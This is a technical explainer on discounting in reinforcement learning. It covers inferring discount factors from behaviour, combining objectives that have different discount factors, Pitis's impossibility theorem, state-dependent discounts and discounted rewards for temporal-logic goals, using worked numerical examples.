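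In the parcel example, let x be the reward for the small parcel now and y the reward for the large one 10 steps later, with λ = 1 and no other rewards. A person's log odds of choosing the large parcel are γ¹⁰y − x. With x = 1 and y = 2, a person with γ = 0.97 chooses it 62% of the time, and one with γ = 0.9 chooses it 42% of the time. Infinitely many pairs of x and y would produce the first percentage, but only x = 1 and y = 2 would produce both.

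The remaining constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but it can create positive circuits in a task that the agent can finish.

The rank condition fails whenever part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including what people do. If people enjoy sunny days but cannot affect the weather, this enjoyment has no influence on their behaviour at any discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward then cannot be identified, however many people are observed. The unidentified part often doesn't matter, because the agent cannot affect the weather either. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features makes it easier to identify. When the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, small errors can change the rank and make the condition misleading.

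### Estimating the discount factor

An observer who knows the rewards but not the discount factor can use the discount window to narrow down γ from behaviour. If the parcel robot fetches the large parcel, its γ lies in that policy's window. If it idles, the observer can infer only that it is either extremely short-sighted or very patient.

Even in a small task, a policy can be optimal for a wide range of discount factors. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues give an example with four states and two actions, in which one policy is optimal from about 0.38 to 0.91 and another from 0.91 up to 1. If the observer allows the person to be only nearly optimal, with a tolerance of 0.1, the range for the second policy grows to 0.09 up to 1, which excludes almost no discount factors.

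When the rewards are unknown too, a person's longest acceptable wait does not separate them from γ. Somebody who waits up to 22 extra steps for a large parcel may have γ = 0.97 and a ratio of 2, or γ = 0.941 and a ratio of 4. Choice frequencies can provide the missing information. Offer the same two parcels with extra waits of 10, 20 and 30 steps, and call the log odds of choosing the large one p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the person discounts by a constant factor, then

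γ¹⁰ = (p₃ − p₂)/(p₂ − p₁).

The rewards and λ cancel. For the person with γ = 0.97, the frequencies are 62%, 52% and 45%, and the unrounded log odds give the correct γ. But if the observer measures the middle frequency as 54% instead of 52%, the estimate of γ comes out above 1. Measuring one frequency to within roughly a percentage point takes about 2,500 choices, so the observer would need many more delays or some prior knowledge of the rewards.

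In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) estimate the discount factors of several experts together with the one reward they share. They show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward explains all the experts or, under a rank condition, exactly one does up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. In the parcel example, if the observer attributes the frequencies of 62% and 42% to people with γ = 0.95 and 0.8, the equations give x = 0.47 and y = 1.58. These rewards fit the frequencies perfectly, but their ratio is 3.35 instead of the true 2.

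More experts make such accidents less likely, because K experts provide Knk equations for only (K + 1)n unknowns. In three small environments with three experts each, Yao and colleagues tried all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination allowed a reward that reproduced all three policies. With only two experts in the simplest environment, every combination allowed a reward that reproduced both policies, and about 40% of these rewards did badly in new tasks. These tests used the experts' exact choice probabilities, which an observer would have to estimate.

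Experts' behaviour contains less information if they always take the best action. The paper's algorithm for this case searches over discount factors and solves for a reward at each combination. A simpler version could assign the same discount factor to experts who behave differently, so the algorithm looks for rewards that clearly separate their policies. In the simplest environment, the algorithm estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but did not match the true values. The rewards it learned still worked well in new tasks, with average errors below 0.04 in all three environments.

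All of this depends on the experts having the same reward function. The paper uses the example of intensive care, where some doctors try to take patients off a ventilator sooner than others, and it interprets an early attempt as a sign of a low discount factor. But a doctor who acts early may care just as much about the following weeks and be more worried about the harm that ventilation does. An observer who assumes a shared reward will mistake that difference in reward for a lower discount factor.

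## Adding up objectives with different discount factors

Suppose an observer has worked out what several people want and how patient each of them is, and an engineer now wants one agent to serve them all. An obvious approach is to compute each person's return with that person's own discount factor and add up the results. This gives the weighted discounted criterion,

V(π) = Σₖ wₖ E[rₖ(s₀, a₀) + γₖ rₖ(s₁, a₁) + γₖ² rₖ(s₂, a₂) + …],

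where the actions follow the policy π, and objective k has reward rₖ, discount factor γₖ and weight wₖ.

The objectives can also belong to a single person or firm. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, mention manufacturers whose costs fall at different rates. If the price of a component drops by 5% per step and money has a discount factor of 0.99, the cost of buying one component per step has a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94. If wages stay constant, their discount factor is still 0.99. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, gives the further examples of investments with several cash flows and managing projects on different time scales.

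### Why the sum is not time consistent

Suppose two objectives have the same rewards and equal weights, but one has γ = 0.5 and the other has γ = 0.95. Their average gives a reward t steps away a weight of (0.5ᵗ + 0.95ᵗ)/2. An agent that can have a reward of 1 now or 1.3 one step later compares 1 with 1.3 × 0.725 = 0.94 and takes the 1. If both rewards are ten steps further away, it compares 0.30 with 0.37 and plans to wait for the 1.3. Once the ten steps have passed, the first comparison applies and the agent takes the 1 instead. With γ = 0.5 alone it would always take the 1, and with γ = 0.95 alone it would always wait.

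| Steps away | Average weight | Weight one step later, as a fraction of this weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.852 |
| 5 | 0.403 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.949 |

The agent prefers to wait whenever the fraction in the last column is above 1/1.3 ≈ 0.769, so its preference already reverses when the choice moves from one step ahead to the present.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that this bias towards the present appears in every weighted sum that gives positive weight to at least two people with different discount factors, provided that everyone gets the same utility from each reward. A group whose discount factors range evenly from 0 to 1 discounts hyperbolically. The fraction in the last column rises towards the largest discount factor because the other terms shrink faster. Ten steps ahead, the objective with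 γ = 0.5 has only 0.16% of the weight. Changing the initial weights only delays this. If the γ = 0.5 objective starts with 99% of the weight, the patient one still has the larger share from step 8 onwards.

### How the best plan changes with time

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with γ = 0.5, and work brings a reward of 0.3 with γ = 0.9. Discounted to step 0, playing at step t adds 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ to the total and working adds 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. Playing adds more at step 0 (0.5 against 0.3), but working adds more at step 1 (0.27 against 0.25) and at every later step. The best plan is therefore to play once and then work forever, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. Working from the start gives 3, and playing forever gives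 1.

No stationary policy can match this plan. The task has only one state, so a stationary policy plays with the same probability p at every step and earns 3 − 2p, which is at most 3. With a single discount factor, there is always an optimal stationary policy. Feinberg and Shwartz showed in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* that even a finite task may have no optimal stationary policy, but that every finite task has an optimal policy that is stationary from some step N onwards. Before step N, the action depends only on the state and the time.

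Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, set out how to find N. The method starts with the largest discount factor, γ₁, and finds the actions in each state that are optimal for that objective alone. Let ε be the smallest loss to that objective from a single action outside this set. Compared on the same scale, the most that the other objectives could gain from such an action at step n is

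Σ (γₖ/γ₁)ⁿ Dₖ,

where Dₖ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns for objective k, including its weight. Every ratio γₖ/γ₁ is below 1, so this sum eventually drops below ε. After that, an optimal plan can use only actions that are optimal for the objective with the largest discount factor. If several such actions remain, the method chooses between them using the next largest discount factor, and so on. It then works backwards from step N to find the earlier actions.

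In the work example, one step of play reduces the work objective by 0.3, and the play objective's return can range from 0 to 1. (0.5/0.9)ⁿ first falls below 0.3 at n = 3, so the agent must work from step 3 onwards at the latest. Solving backwards from there gives play, work, work for the first three steps.

In the long run, the agent acts as if the most patient objective were the only one, so a mistake in that objective's reward or discount factor affects everything the agent does after step N. The other discount factors determine how long the agent takes to start acting this way. If γ for play is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the agent plays for five steps before it starts to work, and if γ for play is 0.9 or more, the agent never works. Carmon points out that ε approaches zero as γ₁ approaches a value at which two policies tie, and N then grows without limit.

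Other ways of combining short-term and long-term goals may never lead to a stationary policy. Carmon and Shwartz describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between a reward of 3 that takes two steps and a reward of 4 that takes four. If the discounting is constant except that every sixth step counts double, no optimal policy ever becomes stationary. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* adds a discounted return to an average reward, but Feinberg and Shwartz note that an optimal policy may then not exist. Suppose an agent values play by its discounted return, with γ = 0.5, and work by its long-run average reward. It can always do better by playing for one more step before it starts to work, since a finite delay does not change the average, but if it plays forever, it earns nothing from work.

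### Limits with their own discount factors

A designer can also maximise one objective and set a limit on each of the others, instead of adding them together. This makes the problem a constrained MDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, describes the usual version, in which all the rewards share a discount factor. The timing of each action matters more when the discount factors differ.

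Suppose the agent has to maximise the return from work, at γ = 0.9, while keeping the expected return from play, at γ = 0.5, at 0.6 or higher. Early play contributes most to the limit for each unit of work it displaces. The agent should therefore play at step 0, which contributes 0.5, then play with probability 0.4 at step 1, which contributes the missing 0.1, and work from then on. Simpler kinds of policy do worse:

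| Kind of policy | Best return from work |
|---|---|
| May depend on time and randomise | 2.59 |
| May depend on time, no randomising | 2.46 |
| Stationary, may randomise | 1.20 |
| Stationary, no randomising | 0 |

Feinberg and Shwartz show in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* that if any policy satisfies the limits, some optimal policy becomes stationary and stops randomising after a finite number of steps. Before then it may randomise, but this adds no more extra actions than there are limits. They also give a linear programme for approximate solutions. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) provides an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for one discounted cost with a limit on another.

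Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, consider only the policies in the last row of the table. They turn the search into a mixed integer programme, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist, which gave them the first computationally feasible algorithm for finding such policies with several discount factors. These policies need neither a clock nor a random number generator, and people can easily inspect them. The restriction is at its worst in the work example, because the agent has only one state and so must do the same thing for ever. In a larger task the state often indicates how far the work has progressed, so the loss may be much smaller.

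All these limits apply to expected returns. A limit on the probability of a bad outcome, such as "the discounted damage stays below 5 in 99% of runs", is much harder to handle exactly. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) allows a different discount factor for each such limit. It links the problem to the unsolved question of whether some infinite sequence of zeros and ones has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given number.

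### Committing, replanning and anticipating

In the work example, the agent gets a return of 3.2 if it keeps to the plan it made at step 0. If it instead makes a new plan at every step and counts time from the present, it faces the same choice at step 1 as at step 0, so it again decides to play once and work afterwards. It ends up playing forever and gets a return of 1, the lowest of any stationary policy. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023), which studies discount factors that change over time, distinguishes static policies from dynamic ones, which may depend on the time step. The agent needs a dynamic policy to carry out its original plan, and replanning at every step leaves it following a static policy that it never chose.

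An engineer can build the replanning agent by accident, by writing a program that stores only the current state and looks for the plan with the highest weighted sum of returns, using the initial weights. Such a program does not record that it has already played.

A more sophisticated agent anticipates that it will change its mind and treats its later selves as other players in a game. It looks for a policy from which no later self would want to deviate. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) takes this approach for groups deciding when to stop something. An agent that anticipates changing its mind may also take precautions. In the earlier choice between 1 after ten steps and 1.3 after eleven, waiting is worth 0.07 more at the start, so the agent would give up as much as 0.07 for a lock that prevents it from taking the 1.

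In the work example, anticipation alone does not help. If later selves ignore the past, playing now doesn't affect what they do, so every self plays. But if they all follow the rule "play at step 0, then work, and if anyone breaks this rule, play forever", each later self gets 3 for working and 1 for playing, so it chooses to work, and the first self gets the full 3.2. Both patterns are equilibria, so telling the agent to play the game between its selves well does not determine what it will do.

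### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis asks whether a better way of combining objectives could avoid the problem. Consider a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob. It compares possible futures, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis makes four assumptions:

- **Rational choice.** Alice's, Bob's and the robot's preferences each satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each of them maximises the expected value of some function V.
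- **Dynamic consistency.** The ranking of two continuations before an action is the same as their ranking after it. Together with the first assumption, this gives V = R + γ · V(next), where R and γ may depend on the current state and action.
- **Pareto indifference.** If Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two futures, so is the robot. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the robot's value is then a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant.
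- **Technical conditions.** The method has to work for any preferences Alice and Bob might have, and each of them must be able to influence the result, so neither weight is zero.

No method satisfies all four if the task offers at least three policies of which none is a random mixture of the other two. To see why, take two continuations after some action. Let Δ₁ be the difference between their values for Alice once the action is over, and Δ₂ the difference for Bob. We can compute the difference for the robot before the action by discounting each person's part first and then adding, or by adding first and then applying the robot's own discount factor γ. The results must agree:

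w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

We can choose two continuations between which Alice is indifferent and Bob is not. Then Δ₁ = 0, and the equation gives γ = γ₂. We can also choose two between which only Bob is indifferent, and then the equation gives γ = γ₁. The robot can therefore satisfy the assumptions only if Alice and Bob have the same discount factor.

The equation uses the same weights before and after the action because the proof assumes that the robot's preferences are Markovian, meaning they depend on the current state but not on how the robot got there. Pitis concludes that a robot serving people with different discount factors needs a reward that depends on history, even if Alice's and Bob's own rewards do not.

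### One extra number per objective

If the weights may change, the equation has a simple solution. After each action, multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor. In the work example, both weights start at 1:

| Step | Weight of play | Weight of work | Gain from playing now | Gain from working now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
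| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

The agent can now make a new plan at every step and will still play once and then work. It does not need to remember its whole history, only one number yᵢ for each objective, which it updates by

yᵢ ← yᵢ · γᵢ/γ.

The axioms do not determine the agent's own discount factor γ, which the table sets to 1. With γ = 0.9, the numbers after one step are 0.56 and 1, and work is ahead, 0.3 to 0.28. Changing γ multiplies all the values after a given history by the same amount, so it does not change which plan is best from then on.

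When the discount factors are constant, yᵢ depends only on the number of steps taken, so tracking the time n works just as well. Carmon turns the weighted criterion into an ordinary MDP this way, by adding n to the state, multiplying each objective's reward by (γₖ/γ₁)ⁿ and discounting everything by γ₁. Pitis's yᵢ also work when the discount factors depend on the state or action, in which case two runs of the same length can lead to different weights.

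The remedy gives the starting date a permanent influence. All later decisions follow from the weights at step 0, even if Alice and Bob have since changed their minds. If an engineer restarts the agent every morning and sets the numbers back to 1, it will play every morning. Pitis suggests doing something like this on purpose, by resetting the numbers every N steps, or gradually, by using the rule

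yᵢ ← η · yᵢ · γᵢ/γ + (1 − η) · wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the current initial weight and η is a number between 0 and 1. He calls this historical discounting. In one of his examples, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps towards playing only once every ten steps. With η = 1 it plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.2 by the preferences at the first step. With η = 0.9 it plays once, works for 14 steps and then adopts the new pattern, which is still worth 3.105.

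But η is another parameter that someone can set wrongly. In the original example with γ = 0.9, the agent plays once if η is above 0.9, plays several times before switching to work if η is between 0.6 and 0.9, and never works if η is lower. With γ = 1, the two thresholds move to about 0.67 and 0.91, so γ now affects what the agent does. Pitis regards the choice of γ as a normative question and warns against accepting an answer only because it seems to work.

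### The economists' version

Jackson and Yariv had proved a similar result for groups that choose a common stream of consumption, such as a household or a committee with a budget. They assume that if everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the group. The group's ranking of two streams must also stay the same when both start one period later, and it must not depend on periods in which the streams are identical. If people's discount factors differ, every sufficiently smooth rule that meets these conditions follows the preferences of a single member. The theorem does not involve gambles or assume that the group adds up utilities.

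They also asked people in a laboratory to choose payment streams for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. About a third chose as if they were adding up the payoffs, while the rest also tried to limit inequality.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties, stationarity and time invariance. Stationarity means that today's ranking of two streams does not change if both start a period later. Time invariance means that the group ranks futures the same way whatever the date. Time consistency in the ordinary sense requires only that people still want to carry out today's plan tomorrow. Any two of these properties imply the third, but a group can have time consistency without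 the other two. A weighted sum is time consistent exactly when each person's weight at time t is proportional to wᵢγᵢᵗ, the same rule Pitis later derived for agents. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) likewise finds that changing the weights over time makes consistent choices possible for people who consume and save together.

Millner and Heal argue that such weights can be fairer than constant ones. In their example, impatient Ada and her patient twin Bertha inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally and leaves. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share. A planner with constant weights would want to take some of Bertha's savings to make the shares equal again. A time-consistent planner would leave the sisters alone, because the sisters' weights reflect the whole period since the original division. Millner and Heal find constant weights more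 plausible when the decision-makers themselves change, for instance from one generation to the next.

### Which assumption to give up

Pitis, like Millner and Heal, keeps time consistency and lets the weights depend on the past. This suits a task with a meaningful starting date, such as a contract or a single mission, but is harder to justify for a robot that serves a household for decades. A designer could instead accept inconsistency, as *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) does in its model of a decision-maker. The designer then has to decide whether the agent commits, replans or anticipates. In the work example, that decision determines whether the return is 3.2 or 1.

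Giving up the axioms about gambles is unlikely to help, because Jackson and Yariv's result does not use them. The requirement that the method work for all possible preferences is easier to relax. If one policy is optimal for both Alice and Bob in every state, it maximises the weighted sum at every step for any positive weights, so the conflict never arises. A designer who knows the task can check for this, although there is little need to combine objectives that agree so completely.

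A critic could also reject Pareto indifference and apply one discount factor to everyone. Pitis mentions this possibility and leaves open whether an "objective" time preference exists. A shared discount factor is hard to impose on people who differ in patience, but it overrules nobody's preferences if the objectives are all parts of one designer's goal. The designer then has to choose a single γ again, and some plans are no longer available. In the work example, the agent plays forever under any shared γ, because 0.5 is more than 0.3 at every step.

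Rewriting each reward for the shared discount factor does not solve this. At γ = 0.9, the formula from the parcel example leaves the work objective's rewards unchanged and lowers both of the play objective's rewards by 0.4. The summed reward is then 0.1 for playing and −0.1 for working, so the agent still plays for ever. This happens because the formula preserves each objective's best policy but not the designer's intended trade-off between the two objectives.

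## Discount factors that depend on the state or on the part of the goal

An agent that adds up several returns with different discount factors may have no optimal stationary policy. Another approach is to keep a single return and let the discount depend on what has just happened. Suppose a delivery robot keeps working with probability 0.95 after each stair it climbs and 0.99 after each step along a corridor. With these probabilities as discounts, three stairs multiply the value of everything that follows by 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, and ten corridor steps multiply it by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. If both routes lead to the same delivery, the robot should take the corridor. With a constant γ below 1, it would always take the shorter route, which here is the stairs.

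### A discount for every transition

White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the constant γ with a function γ(s, a, s′), which gives a number from 0 to 1 for each move from state s to state s′ by action a. If γₜ₊₁ is the discount for the move from step t to step t + 1, the return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Rₜ₊₂ + γₜ₊₁γₜ₊₂Rₜ₊₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy π satisfies the Bellman equation, which expresses it in terms of the values of the states that can follow:

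V(s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ(s, a, s′) V(s′)],

with the sum taken over all actions a and next states s′.

A discount of 0 marks the end of a task, because later rewards don't count toward the return. In White's example, an agent walks along a chain of three states and gets −1 per step. Going right from the third state completes the task and takes the agent back to the first. The discount is 0 for that move and 1 for all others, so walking straight through from the first state has a return of −3. The agent can start its next attempt without a special final state or any change to the transition probabilities.

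Attaching the 0 to a state instead of a move would change the task. If every arrival in the first state had a discount of 0, an agent in the second state could step back to the first for a total reward of −1, while finishing properly would give it −2. White shows a similar failure with a taxi that must pick up a passenger and drop them off elsewhere. The taxi loses 1 for most steps and a little more for each turn, and the penalty for turning doubles with a passenger on board. When White set the discount to 0 in the state "at the pickup point with a passenger on board", the taxi picked up the passenger and then kept driving back to the pickup point, because each arrival there removed the penalties for the rest of the journey from its total.

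When the discount for the pickup was 0, the taxi delivered the passenger, but it approached the pickup point without taking into account which way it would have to drive next. Its total reward was −8. With a discount of 0.1 for the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approached from a better direction and got −7.7. In theory, a constant discount should lead to the same route, but in White's test rounding errors led to a worse one.

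### What the axioms allow

White's reasons for a variable discount are practical. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what form of discounting follows from rational preferences. As in his later impossibility theorem, the preferences are Markovian and compare possible futures. Four of the seven axioms are a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The other three concern planning:

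- If two policies produce exactly the same behaviour from some state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- The agent's preferences are dynamically consistent, so taking an action does not change how it ranks the plans that can follow.
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first policy forever, as n grows.

From the first six axioms, Pitis derives

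U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where U(s, a, Π) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π. The proof is short. Before and after the action, the agent ranks the same plans in the same order, including random mixtures of plans. Two utility functions that agree on all such mixtures can differ only by a constant and a positive scale. The constant is the reward R(s, a), and the scale is the discount Γ(s, a). Nothing in the argument requires the scale to be the same for every state and action.

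Since the scale has to be positive, a discount of exactly 0 violates dynamic consistency. For example, when the pickup in White's taxi task has a discount of 0, the agent has no preference before the pickup about which route it will take with the passenger, but it does afterwards.

Pitis also describes preferences that no constant discount can represent. In the example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. The table compares the designer's utilities with the values in a task with γ = 0.9 and rewards chosen to match those utilities in the last five rows.

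| What the agent does | Designer's utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stays on the middle path | 0 | −20 |
| Stays on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, jumps to low now | 80 | 80 |
| Middle, waits a step, then jumps | 70 | 70 |
| High, jumps to middle, then to low | 70 | 70 |
| High, waits a step, then does the same | 60 | 60 |

The fifth row fixes the reward for a step along the middle path at 70 − 80γ, and the last row fixes the reward for a step along the high path at 60 − 70γ. The first reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever is worth 10 more than staying on the high path at every γ below 1. But the designer values staying on the high path 50 more than staying on the middle path. Separate discounts of 0.5 for staying high, 0.875 for staying in the middle and 0.9 for the other moves can reproduce all seven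 utilities.

An agent that finds the best policy does not need the variable discount. Pitis proves that for any constant γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the right optimal values. In the cliff example at γ = 0.9, that function produces the last column, and the agent correctly jumps down at once. An agent that never learns to jump would be better off on the high path, but this reward function ranks the middle path above it. A reward function rewritten for another discount factor can therefore preserve the best policy but incorrectly rank the policies an agent is likely to reach in practice.

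### Discounts above 1

The axioms even allow Γ to exceed 1 in places, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips half the time and lands on the middle path, from which it jumps to the low one. Pitis gives the attempt to stay high a discount of 1.2. Its utility U then satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. The total is finite because the agent stays high with probability 0.5, which makes the effective discount 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per step. If the agent never slipped, its rewards would add up to infinity, but the probability of this is zero.

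Meyer and Epstein had earlier concluded that the discount can never exceed 1, because they required every conceivable sequence of events to have a bounded utility. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which someone repeats the same opening move forever. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, also allow some discounts above 1 and compare them to negative interest rates, which Japan had for eight years from 2016. But they require the sum of the discount weights along every trajectory to stay below a fixed limit. This rules out the slippery path, where the weights grow without limit if the agent never slips.

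The stricter condition also protects against a mistake about the environment. If the agent slips only 20% of the time, its utility for trying to stay high rises from 182.5 to 1,105. Below a slip rate of one in six, the expected total is infinite, so a designer who repairs the path could make the agent value it above everything else.

A variable discount also gives the designer more numbers to get wrong, potentially one for each state and action. Pitis points out that even raising a constant γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of an endless stream of equal rewards by more than 10%. He suggests it may be easier to ask people about long-run totals, such as how much an action affects the expected number of later visits to each state.

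### Goals written in logic

A designer can avoid choosing a discount for each state by deriving the discounts from a description of the goal. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of why a reward alone may not be enough. A robot should reach its goal without hitting anything. One route always reaches the goal, but first hits a table for a single step. The other route reaches the goal without a collision with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the robot stuck against a wall forever. Only the second route can succeed, so it is the right choice for every p below 1.

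Suppose the goal brings a reward of 1 and every step in contact with something brings −r. The robot chooses the second route if

(1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ) > γ − r.

At γ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 achieves this. At p = 0.3, no penalty does, because the risk of getting stuck adds a larger expected penalty than hitting the table, however large r is. In general, a suitable penalty exists only if p is below 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 the slip rate must be under 1%. White's method solves this particular problem. With no penalty and a discount of 0 for any move that hits something, the first route is worth 0 and the second is worth (1 − p)γ.

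Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for stating such goals directly. Its formulas combine statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the depot", using "and", "or", "not" and the time operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The goal above is "no contact until the goal". "Always eventually at the depot" means that the robot must keep returning to the depot forever. An endless run of the system either satisfies a formula or does not, and the agent should maximise the probability that it does. The formula contains no rewards or discount factors.

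To apply reinforcement learning, a program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads which statements are true at each step and keeps track of progress. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it visits certain states of the automaton, called accepting states, infinitely often. For "keep alternating between the depot and the loading bay, and never enter the stairwell", the automaton returns to an accepting state after each completed round and moves to a dead end if the robot enters the stairwell. The agent's state combines the environment's state with the automaton's, so a reward that depends on progress towards the goal is Markovian.

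The automaton's memory has to be detailed enough for the policy to choose the right action. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a robot has to visit two places repeatedly but is in the same combined state each time it chooses between them. A policy that always picks the same action in the same state can't alternate between the two places, so they make the automaton record which places the robot has yet to visit in the current round.

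### Why one discount factor fails

The obvious reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, discounted by a constant γ. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show how this can go wrong. Route a leads to an accepting state and then returns to one every second step, for certain. Route b leads, with probability 0.99, to an accepting state where the agent remains at every step, but otherwise it fails forever. Route a always satisfies the formula, so it is the right choice. Counted from the first possible visit, the returns are

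route a: 1/(1 − γ²)

route b: 0.99/(1 − γ)

Route b has the higher return whenever 0.99(1 + γ) > 1, which is true for every γ above about 0.01. Raising γ makes the problem worse. As γ approaches 1, the agent prefers route b even if that route succeeds only slightly more than half the time, because it gives twice as many visits per step when it succeeds.

A discount that depends on the state can correct for this. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, describe a widely used reward, first proposed in 2020, that has two discount factors:

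- at accepting states, the reward is 1 − γB and the discount is γB
- elsewhere, the reward is 0 and the discount is γ, which is larger than γB

From its first accepting state, route a has the value V = 1 − γB + γBγV, which gives

V = (1 − γB)/(1 − γγB).

Route b is worth exactly 0.99 whatever the discount factors are. With γB = 0.99, route a is worth 0.50 at γ = 0.99, 0.91 at γ = 0.999 and 0.999 at γ = 0.99999. Route a is worth more than route b once γ exceeds about 0.9999.

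Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, state the general result that the expected return from runs that satisfy the formula approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, and the expected return from runs that fail approaches 0 as γB approaches 1. A policy's value is therefore close to its probability of satisfying the formula when both discounts are close enough to 1.

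But γ has to approach 1 faster than γB does. If the two are equal, route a's value approaches 1/2 instead of 1. In general, if there are m ordinary steps between visits to accepting states and 1 − γ is κ times 1 − γB, the value of a route that never fails approaches 1/(1 + κm) as both discounts approach 1. For that value to approach 1, κ has to approach 0.

How small κ must be depends on the environment. The table shows how long the effective horizon of γ must be before the agent chooses a route that never fails over a risky one that, if it succeeds, visits an accepting state at every step. The table assumes γB = 0.99, an effective horizon of only 100 steps.

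| Certain route reaches an accepting state | Risky route succeeds 99% of the time | Risky route succeeds 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| every 2 steps | 9,800 steps | 99,000 steps |
| every 10 steps | 88,000 steps | 890,000 steps |
| every 100 steps | 970,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

A designer who knows neither the length of the rounds nor the success rate of the alternatives cannot tell which row and column apply. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out that such methods in general preserve the optimal policy only if the designer knows certain parameters that depend on the transition probabilities. Cai and colleagues claim that their method is guaranteed to find the policy with the highest probability of success, given "appropriate" reward and discount functions, but these are hard to choose in an unknown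 environment.

The discount at accepting states can also be too low. A run that visits accepting states 100 times and then fails forever can score up to 1 − γB¹⁰⁰, which is 0.63 at γB = 0.99. The agent would prefer a policy that always produces such a run to one that satisfies the formula with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails immediately. To avoid this mistake, γB must be above about 0.991, and the threshold rises with the number of visits before the failure.

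### No discount between successes

Since γ has to be so close to 1, some researchers set it to 1. Route a is then worth exactly 1 at any γB, but the learning algorithm can arrive at wrong values. In an example by Xuan and colleagues, an agent chooses between an accepting state and a dead end, and stays wherever it goes. The Bellman equation gives the accepting state a value of 1. For the dead end, the equation reduces to V = V, which any number satisfies. If the algorithm settles on 2, the agent chooses the dead end.

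The true value of a dead end is 0, and Xuan and colleagues prove that requiring this makes the solution unique. The requirement covers every group of states that contains no accepting state, that the agent cannot leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. An algorithm that has yet to explore the environment doesn't know which groups these are. Xuan and Wang show that it may not need to know. If it starts with every estimate at zero and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, the estimates in these groups stay at zero and the others converge to the correct values. After k updates, the largest error is at most

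(1 − (1 − γB)εⁿ)^⌊k/(n + 1)⌋

times the largest true value. Here ε is a lower bound on the transition probabilities that are not zero, n is the number of non-accepting states outside the dead-end groups, and the brackets mean rounding down. In their test with three states, certain transitions and γB = 0.99, the bound falls by 1% every three updates. The actual error fell at that rate for the first three updates and then by 1% every two. For ε = 0.1 and n = 10, the bound would take some 50 trillion updates to fall to a hundredth, so it guarantees convergence without promising a useful speed.

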